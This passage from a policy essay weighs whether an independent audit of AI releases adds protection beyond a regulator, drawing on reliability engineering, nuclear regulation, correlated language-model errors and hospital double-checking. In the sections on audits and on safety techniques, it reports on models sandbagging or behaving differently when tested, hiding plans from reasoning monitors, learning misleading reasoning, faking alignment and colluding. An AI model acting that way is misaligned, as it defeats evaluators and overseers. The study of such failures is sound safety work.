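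The fee hardly matters, because most of the audit's cost comes from delaying safe models. A free audit would move the break-even point only to 0.51. If the false alarms were as correlated as the misses, the break-even point would rise to about 0.55, because the auditor would often delay models that the regulator was going to delay anyway.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of proposed releases that are unsafe.

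| Share of releases that are unsafe | Loss avoided if misses are unrelated | Fee plus extra wrongful delays | The audit pays while r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $7 million | $11.5 million | Never pays |
| 1% | $14 million | $11.4 million | 0.14 |
| 2% | $28 million | $11.3 million | 0.46 |
| 5% | $70 million | $11.0 million | 0.64 |

If fear of lawsuits cut the share of unsafe releases from 2 percent to 1 percent, the audit would be worthwhile only if its misses were largely independent of the regulator's. Liability and a second check before release are therefore partly substitutes, at least if the regulator and the auditor each work as hard as they would alone.

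The case for a single check also looks stronger than the multiplication suggests. At r = 0.4, the audit lowers the combined miss rate from 20 percent to 13.3 percent. A regulator that improved its own tests enough to reach that rate, without stopping more safe models, would do as well and spare developers the extra delays. A legislature would have to ask whether better tests or the audit would cost less.

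### Common causes

A common-cause failure is one fault or false assumption that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once, such as a flood that disables both backup pumps. Engineers have long had to estimate how often this happens. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modeling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

The most widely used method is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and a fraction, β, whose cause also disables its partner. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, both fail with a probability of about

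βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in a million. But if β is 10 percent, a shared cause disables both about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as independence would imply. A third identical pump would barely help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every pump. Halving β would halve the risk. When failures are this rare, β nearly equals the correlation r.

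The assumption that a shared cause always disables every check is crude, but it rightly draws attention to shared causes. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers estimate β with a scored checklist about how far apart the components are, how much their designs differ and who maintains them. A legislature could similarly ask whether a regulator and an auditor run the same tests, take their data from the developer and recruit from the same few laboratories. It would have trouble turning the answers into an estimate of β, because nobody has the records of failed AI audits needed to calibrate the scores.

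### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A spare pump is useful because pumps usually wear out at different times, but a spare copy of a computer program has exactly the same bugs as the original. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws this contrast between physical wear and design faults.

Engineers tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that a majority vote can overrule one team's bug. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two to run signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method's main drawback was that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and interest has revived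 now that language models write programs cheaply.

Multi-version programming assumes that teams working separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

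Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. On the statistical test that Knight and Leveson used, a score above 2.33 would reject independence with 99 percent confidence, and the score was 100.51.

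About half of the 45 faults turned up in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle at one point could be 180 degrees as well as zero. A preliminary analysis found every shared fault at both universities, so using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults.

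In this experiment, which people often cite against redundancy, a pair of programs in which either could raise the alarm would have missed about one-fiftieth as much as a single program. By the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 tests in a million, and two picked at random failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, two programs would have failed together on about 0.4 tests in a million. If all the programs had failed equally often, these figures would imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between their failures.

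Correlation therefore does more harm when failures are rarer. A correlation of 0.02 made joint failures among the programs about 36 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. For a regulator and an auditor with miss rates of 20 and 30 percent, the same correlation would raise the joint miss rate only from 6 percent to 6.4 percent. A claim that two checks will let through only one dangerous model in a million requires almost perfect independence, but a more modest claim can hold even when the checks' failures overlap considerably.

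Knight and Leveson did not know whether their result would apply to other problems, and the programs they tested were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused these critics of misdescribing it. The practical question is now whether several versions are better than one version that gets the whole budget. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) accepted that experiments had found diverse software more reliable "on average" than a single version. That average doesn't settle the question for a particular system or a particular pair of legal checks.

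### Why hard cases are hard for everyone

People can fail together without copying from one another or sharing a teacher. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a simple model. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

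E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is what multiplication predicts. A variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as that, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to auditors. Suppose four-fifths of unsafe models have ordinary problems, which any one auditor misses 5 percent of the time, and one-fifth have subtle problems, which an auditor misses 80 percent of the time. Each auditor then misses 20 percent of unsafe models overall. Multiplying 20 percent by 20 percent gives 4 percent, but two auditors would both miss 13 percent, nearly all of them models with subtle problems. This is because a second auditor cuts the miss rate for ordinary problems from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but for subtle problems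 only from 80 percent to 64 percent.

This makes the correlation easy to underestimate. If a regulator tested the two auditors by planting only ordinary problems in a developer's records, their misses would look unrelated, because in this example the whole correlation comes from the difference between ordinary and subtle cases. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. The r in the cost calculation has the same weakness, because it is an average over cases and the cases that matter most are probably the least typical.

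Choosing checks that tend to fail on different cases can avoid this problem. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative, so programs developed by two different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

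Suppose half of unsafe releases happen because staff skipped tests, and half because the tests were badly designed. An auditor who reads the records misses 5 percent of the skipped tests and 55 percent of the bad designs. A regulator that runs its own tests on the model misses 35 percent of the releases with skipped tests and 5 percent of those with bad designs. Their overall miss rates are again 30 and 20 percent, but only 2.25 percent of unsafe releases get past both, and the correlation between their misses is about −0.2. This is the best argument for pairing a process audit with an outcome standard instead of hiring two auditors. It depends on the regulator running its own tests, because a regulator that relied on the developer's results would be misled by the same bad designs as the auditor.

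Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence in this sense is a property of a pair of checks, so separate ownership and management don't guarantee it. For AI models that write and test software, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio above one means that the builder and checker share blind spots.

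Planted flaws may be the only practical way to measure the correlation between two checks' misses before a release. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence at the tiny failure rates such software needs. For frontier models, the obstacle is the small number of cases. If developers proposed 50 releases a year and 2 percent were unsafe, the regulator would see about one unsafe release a year. Over 50 years, about three unsafe models would get past both checks if the misses were unrelated, and about seven would if the correlation were 0.4. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, and some of the missed models might never be identified as unsafe.

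### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers also combine checks to judge how confident to be in a single system, without counting misses. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether a reactor's control software is safe enough to accept. The operator may offer two separate arguments, or legs, that it is. One leg might concern how carefully the supplier built the software, and the other what outsiders found when they examined and tested it.

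Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much the second leg adds. Each leg consists of evidence and assumptions. Suppose a leg's evidence leaves a 10 percent doubt about the claim even if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10 percent chance that the assumptions are false. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, the total doubt is 0.9 × 10% + 10%, or 19 percent, so a single leg gives 81 percent confidence.

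With two such legs, the result depends on b, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. The doubt is 0.1 × (1 − b) + b. Confidence rises to 89.1 percent if b is 1 percent, and to 85.5 percent if b is 5 percent. If b is 10 percent, the assumptions always fail together and confidence stays at 81 percent, the same as with one leg. Confidence can't pass 90 percent in this version because Bloomfield and Littlewood treated two sound legs as no better than one. When they assumed instead that two sound legs made the claim certain, and that the assumptions were independent, confidence reached 97.2 percent.

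For an AI developer, the process leg might be an audit showing that staff ran every test in the safety framework, which assumes that those tests measure the danger. The product leg might be a report from outside experts who tried and failed to get the model to help with a pathogen. If the experts wrote their own tests, their assumptions could hold even where the developer's did not. If they reused the developer's questions, a flaw in those questions would undermine both legs, and running them ten times as often would not help.

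Even separate assumptions may fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought that finding one false assumption should make an assessor doubt the others, because it suggests a poor understanding of the system overall. They also cited research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though scientists around the world were checking one another's work.

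Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model with two arguments, or legs. The first was a long run of tests without a failure, which assumes whoever judges the results can recognize a failure. The second was a mathematical proof that the program matched its specification, which assumes the specification is right. In a favorable example, each argument alone left a 12 percent doubt, and the two together left 4.5 percent. In another, adding the proof to the tests cut the doubt only from 7.4 percent to 6.2 percent. The gain shrank as the two assumptions became more closely correlated.

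Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second successful check lowered confidence. In one, successful tests gave 99.96 percent confidence, and adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7 percent. The assessor initially believed that a program written to a correct specification had only about a 1 percent chance of being free of faults. Littlewood and Wright also assumed that any program would pass a check against a wrong specification. A successful proof was therefore more likely if the specification was wrong, and it raised the assessor's doubt about the specification from about 0.04 percent to almost 4 percent. They conceded that some of these numbers looked unrealistic and did not claim that real experts would reason this way.

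Something similar could easily happen with audits, though. Suppose 10 percent of auditors approve everything, and careful auditors find no deviations at only 5 percent of companies. A spotless report then has a 69 percent chance of coming from an auditor who approves everything, so a report that listed a few minor deviations would be more reassuring.

### British practice for nuclear software

British nuclear regulators have used two-legged arguments for decades, including for the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guidance to inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls the process leg "production excellence". This leg requires the operator to show that the supplier followed recognized standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The other leg, "independent confidence-building", calls for a team independent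 of the supplier to examine the finished software, preferably with different methods. EDF Energy's safety report for the UK EPR reactor design (2012) covers both legs.

Under the guidance, if the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must do more than correct them, because they cast doubt on the process that let them through. The operator must also look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks. Inspectors may expect less from one leg if the other is strong, but both have to be sound. A developer's excellent paperwork would not make up for poor test results. The Illinois act has no equivalent rule, so an outside team could find serious faults in a model without anyone having to reopen a favorable audit of the company's procedures.

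Even with two good legs, ONR regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating that rate with 99 percent confidence by testing alone takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble the demands the system will face. Reactor designers can describe those demands fairly well, but AI developers can't describe what attackers will do when they change their methods each time one stops working, so a long run of successful tests would justify much less confidence.

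ONR also does not let operators claim a better figure by multiplying the failure rates of weak safeguards. Without a robust justification, an operator can claim only that a software system fails no more than about three times in ten. Three such systems would all fail together less than 3 percent of the time if their failures were independent. Because shared software faults are hard to rule out, ONR advises inspectors to accept a combined figure of about 10 percent at best. If the operator wants to claim a lower figure, it advises them to consider putting each system through the full two-legged procedure.

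## Whether checks on AI fail independently

Nuclear inspectors can use decades of experience to judge how much two safeguards have in common, but checks on AI are too new for that. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, and have usually found a large overlap. The evidence on audits is indirect, because nobody seems to have compared what a developer's risk assessment missed with what its auditor missed.

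### The official case for layers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define defense in depth as several independent, overlapping layers of protection, so that if one fails, others still work. They compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each sometimes fail but together prevent many infections. For AI, the layers might include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, and controlling sales of the materials needed for a biological attack. They conclude that every current technique has flaws, but layering "can offer much stronger protection".

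Layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about broad social effects such as lost jobs. There is little evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. Models developed separately by different companies may still share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

The last of these matters most for combining checks, because independence is part of the definition. A chemical supplier who checks a customer's identity doesn't rely on the AI model. But if a company filters its model's answers with a second copy of the same model, the added layer isn't very independent.

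### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much AI safety techniques share weaknesses. They note that if ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing and always fail together, the chance that they all fail is still 10 percent, ten times that of a single technique with a 1 percent chance of failing.

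Four of the seven techniques studied rely on some form of feedback. Companies can train a model on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback) or on another AI's ratings (AI feedback). In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

The other three work differently. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

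Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
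| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

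The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, so adding one to the other would cover none of those six. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommended more research on combining them, though they knew of no leading AI system trained with debate.

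The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai called it exploratory. They filled in the table by argument, and an entry means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques with the same weakness could still fail on different occasions, so the table doesn't show how correlated their failures are. Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai warn in the text that AIs working on separate subtasks in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but their table shows the technique as having neither problem.

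Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they considered promising because they differ so much from training methods. Audits belong to that group, so the analysis is less useful for deciding whether to require an audit than for carrying one out. An auditor judging whether a safety framework is adequate could ask whether its layers would all fail under the same condition.

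### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the models matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent expected from random guessing.

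Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but choosing another company's model did not guarantee different ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An auditor could easily pick a tool from another company and get nearly the same blind spots. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made each model.

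Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent.

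Those models are now old, but newer ones don't seem more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reported on recent versions of GPT, Claude and Grok. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. On 300 cases from a dataset made for safety training, their average accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60.

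In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

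Both papers convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
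| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last column describes how much separate information a panel provides. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the panel's accuracy. The trio of GPT, Claude and Grok was right slightly more often by majority vote than the mixed panel of eleven (93.3 percent against 91.5 percent) because its members were individually better judges.

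The comparable figures for human annotators in Kohli's data ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so the annotators were more independent than the models but far from fully independent. The gap between people and models may be larger in forecasting, which is closer to what a risk assessor does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

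It isn't clear why the overlap is so large. Eckhardt and Lee argued that programmers' errors overlap because some problems are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the main panel's shortfall from what independent judges would achieve. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may have missed items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

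### Exceptions and a possible remedy

Some pairs of models do look independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But 62 tasks is a small set, and Claude and Gemini were much more alike in the forecasting study. A low correlation on one kind of task may not hold on another, so a regulator would have to test the pair on the work it wanted them to do.

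Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more similar than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model. This is a reason to be careful with results like those of Kim and colleagues, though it can't explain why models also fail together when they write programs.

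The best remedy in these studies was to combine very different judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. On average, the leading models were wrong in 11 percent of cases and the small ones in 34 percent. By the formula for two imperfect checks, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5.5 percent of cases, and a leading model and a small one in about 4.8 percent. The small model is much less accurate, but it catches slightly more of the leading model's errors than a second leading model would because its own errors are different. However, the mixed pair would disagree in 35 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement.

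The rule for combining opinions also affects how well the checks work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a minority gives. A rule that lets either of two examiners stop a release acts on a lone objection, but it also produces more false alarms.

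### Programs that AI models write

Two studies from 2026 returned to the question Knight and Leveson asked about human programmers, which was whether separately written programs fail independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. On average, 66 percent of program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle, the figure rose to 72 percent.

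A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. An auditor who used the developer's own model and told it to be skeptical would therefore probably get a much less independent second opinion than one who used a different model.

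In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original interceptor experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the screening tests, and 27 of those then ran a million tests without a failure. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

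Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues considered strong evidence that the method is useful. But a single program accounted for more than half of the failures, and two good programs can outvote one bad one. The worst groups of three failed on 419 tests, about as many as the other faulty programs did on average. Redundancy seems to protect much better against one incompetent checker than against a mistake that many competent checkers make.

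### What a risk assessment and an audit have in common

None of these experiments involved an audit of an AI company. A risk assessment and an audit also depend on people, records and tests, several of which could lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

The most direct link between checks is their shared reliance on the developer's own test results. Suppose staff test whether a model can break into computer networks, but a setup error leaves it without a working command line, so it scores close to zero. The risk assessor concludes that the model is harmless, and an auditor who sees only the score agrees. Bengio and colleagues document that developers often don't tell outsiders how their models did on internal tests. How often auditors would repeat such an error is conjecture, but an auditor with no other evidence about the model could hardly avoid it.

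Developers and auditors may also depend on the same few evaluation firms. A firm might design a biology test for a developer and later sell the same test to the auditor. If the test left out the hardest laboratory step, both would misjudge how much the model could help a novice. This is conjecture too, since the studies above compared models, not firms. A regulator could investigate it fairly easily by requiring auditors to name whoever supplied their tests.

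There is better evidence on whether AI tools fail independently. A developer might use one model to search 50,000 test conversations for dangerous advice, and the auditor might recheck them with another company's model. Hossain and colleagues measured the overlap between models used as judges on standard test sets, though not in audits. Ghanem notes that two organizations could license the same model and still count as independent under IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software.

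A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have done worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model might refuse to steal data from an obviously fictional company when the developer and then an auditor test it, but help a real user steal data. Using separate teams and tests wouldn't help if the model could recognize both tests as artificial. Researchers have observed models behaving differently under testing, but they don't know how often this would fool two examiners in a row.

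The last link is a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A developer and an auditor might both search this text for signs that a model planned to switch off a security log. If the model switched off the log without writing down its plan, both would find nothing. Bengio and colleagues consider monitoring this text effective for spotting flawed reasoning. But they also cite experiments in which monitoring was unreliable, and others in which models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning learned to mislead. Nobody has measured how often monitoring misleads both a developer and an auditor about the same model.

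### What would make an audit a different check

An audit adds most when it can catch the mistakes developers are likely to make in their own assessments. To compare what auditors could catch with different kinds of access, consider a hypothetical 100 unsafe models that developers wrongly cleared. In 20 cases, staff skipped tests, and in 35, the tests were badly designed. In another 20, an employee knew of a problem that never reached the files. In the remaining 25, the model behaved better in tests than in real use.

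An auditor who only reads the files can catch at most the 20 cases of skipped tests. An auditor who also has direct access to the model and runs its own tests could catch the 35 cases of badly designed tests too, which raises the limit to 55. If the auditor buys its tests from the developer's supplier, that could undo much of the gain. Private interviews with staff raise the limit to 75, because an engineer can mention the broken command line that nobody wrote down.

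Finding the last 25 cases probably requires checking the model at another time. Some months after release, an auditor could compare the model's test results with records of its real use, and could use test methods that didn't exist before. That may be too late to prevent harm, and the auditor would still depend on the developer for the records. Examining a model's internal workings might reveal some of these cases earlier. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which this helped evaluators find harmful behavior, but they say such methods are not yet common.

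Separate funding can increase how many of the catchable cases an auditor reports, though it doesn't make new kinds of cases catchable. Auditors who depend on the company for their next contract may keep quiet about what they find, as many did in Gujarat. The order of work also matters because, as Ghanem points out, people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. An auditor could avoid this with little extra work by writing down an estimate of the risk before opening the developer's assessment.

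*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict and act on their surroundings, recommends that layered safeguards have partly independent observations, models and authority. Authority is easy to overlook, but an auditor who has excellent tests but can't stop or delay a release depends on the developer or an official to act on the results.

By this measure, the Illinois act guarantees little, because it explicitly entitles the auditor only to materials. In the example, the auditor would be guaranteed a chance to catch only the 20 cases of skipped tests, though an auditor who negotiated broader access could do much better under the same law.

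## How an added check can weaken the others

The earlier calculation for two imperfect checks assumed that each examiner works as hard as it would alone. If a regulator is less careful because an auditor is also looking, or a developer is less careful because both are, the second check can reduce the protection the first one gave.

The case for a single decisive check therefore goes well beyond the complaint about paying twice. Suppose a legislature takes the money it would have split between a regulator and an auditor and gives it all to one agency, with full access to models, records and staff and the power to stop a release. The agency can hire the few people who understand the work instead of competing with an auditor for them. It has nobody to rely on and nobody to blame. If a dangerous model gets out, everyone knows who approved it. Such an agency might well catch more than two half-funded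 bodies that each expect the other to find the problem. (Liability alone would not do as the single check for catastrophes, because developers could not pay for them.)

### Less effort when someone else is checking

Suppose an examiner's reputation suffers whenever an unsafe model gets through, whoever missed it. By working harder, the examiner can raise the share of unsafe models it catches from 70 to 80 percent. If it is the only check, the extra work stops ten more out of every hundred. If a partner already catches 80 percent, and the two miss models independently, the same work stops only two more, because the partner would have caught the other eight. Since the extra effort now achieves only a fifth as much, the examiner may not make it.

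Two examiners can each rely on the other to catch what they miss. For example, each might catch 80 percent of unsafe models when working alone but only 50 percent when relying on the other. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5) and together catch 75 percent, less than either would catch alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, together they catch only 65 percent.

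This result is easy to reverse, because a second check does harm in this model only if both examiners slacken a great deal. If their misses are independent, the pair does better than one examiner alone as long as each still catches more than about 55 percent. At 60 percent each, they catch 84 percent together. If only one relaxes to 50 percent and the other stays at 80, they catch 90 percent. Even at 50 percent each, they could do better than one examiner alone if they concentrated on different dangers, so that one tended to catch what the other missed.

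After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One reason was "social shirking", in which each guard does less because others are on duty. In his example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

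Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the example depends heavily on each new guard cutting the others' effectiveness by 15 points. Bunn also tried cuts of 15 percent and 5 percent of the current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their failures are independent.

| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Cuts their effectiveness by 15% | Cuts it by 5% |
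|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard helps, and the damage comes from adding many more. No public data showed which column was closest to the truth. Bunn also described an effect in the opposite direction. Some guards at American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. An auditor facing a large developer's lawyers might also be more willing to report a serious problem if a regulator was likely to back the finding.

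Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found that shirking alone wasted guards but did not lower security. However, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that every guard would stay at least 55 percent effective no matter how many others there were, so the simulation could hardly have produced a collapse like the one in Sagan's example.

### Double-checking in hospitals

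Hospitals offer better evidence than guard forces, because many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36 of these, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers called "primed" checking.

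For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. That may be because nurses who ask for a check want a thorough one, but the checks weren't assigned at random, so it may also be because careful nurses ask more often. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

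The study suggests that a second check adds little when the second person starts from the first person's answer. An auditor who begins by reading the developer's conclusion that a model is safe is in much the same position as the primed nurse. The study doesn't show, however, that the first nurse became less careful.

Double-checking looks somewhat better in trials that assigned the checks. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018), Kruse and colleagues reported in 1992 that double-checking on geriatric wards lowered the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, but they doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. At the rate Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because checking an elderly patient's tablets probably takes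 less time than checking a child's injection. The trial also relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors.

In a 2018 simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, Douglass and colleagues planted two mistakes. Nurses working alone noticed a wrong dose 9 percent of the time, and pairs noticed it 33 percent of the time. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54 and 100 percent. If the two nurses in a pair had missed errors independently, pairs would have caught only about 17 and 79 percent. The pairs did better than that, whereas shirking would have made them do worse. But the groups handled different drugs, there were only about 20 pairs in each, and observers were watching the nurses.

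Ordinary practice is usually less thorough. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026) lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, still thought hospitals should keep independent double-checks but use them judiciously. It argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that a shortage of good studies was no reason to drop them. The same seems right for AI, where a legislature would probably get more from a few truly independent reviews of the most dangerous models than from a routine second look at every release.

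### Taking bigger risks behind a safeguard

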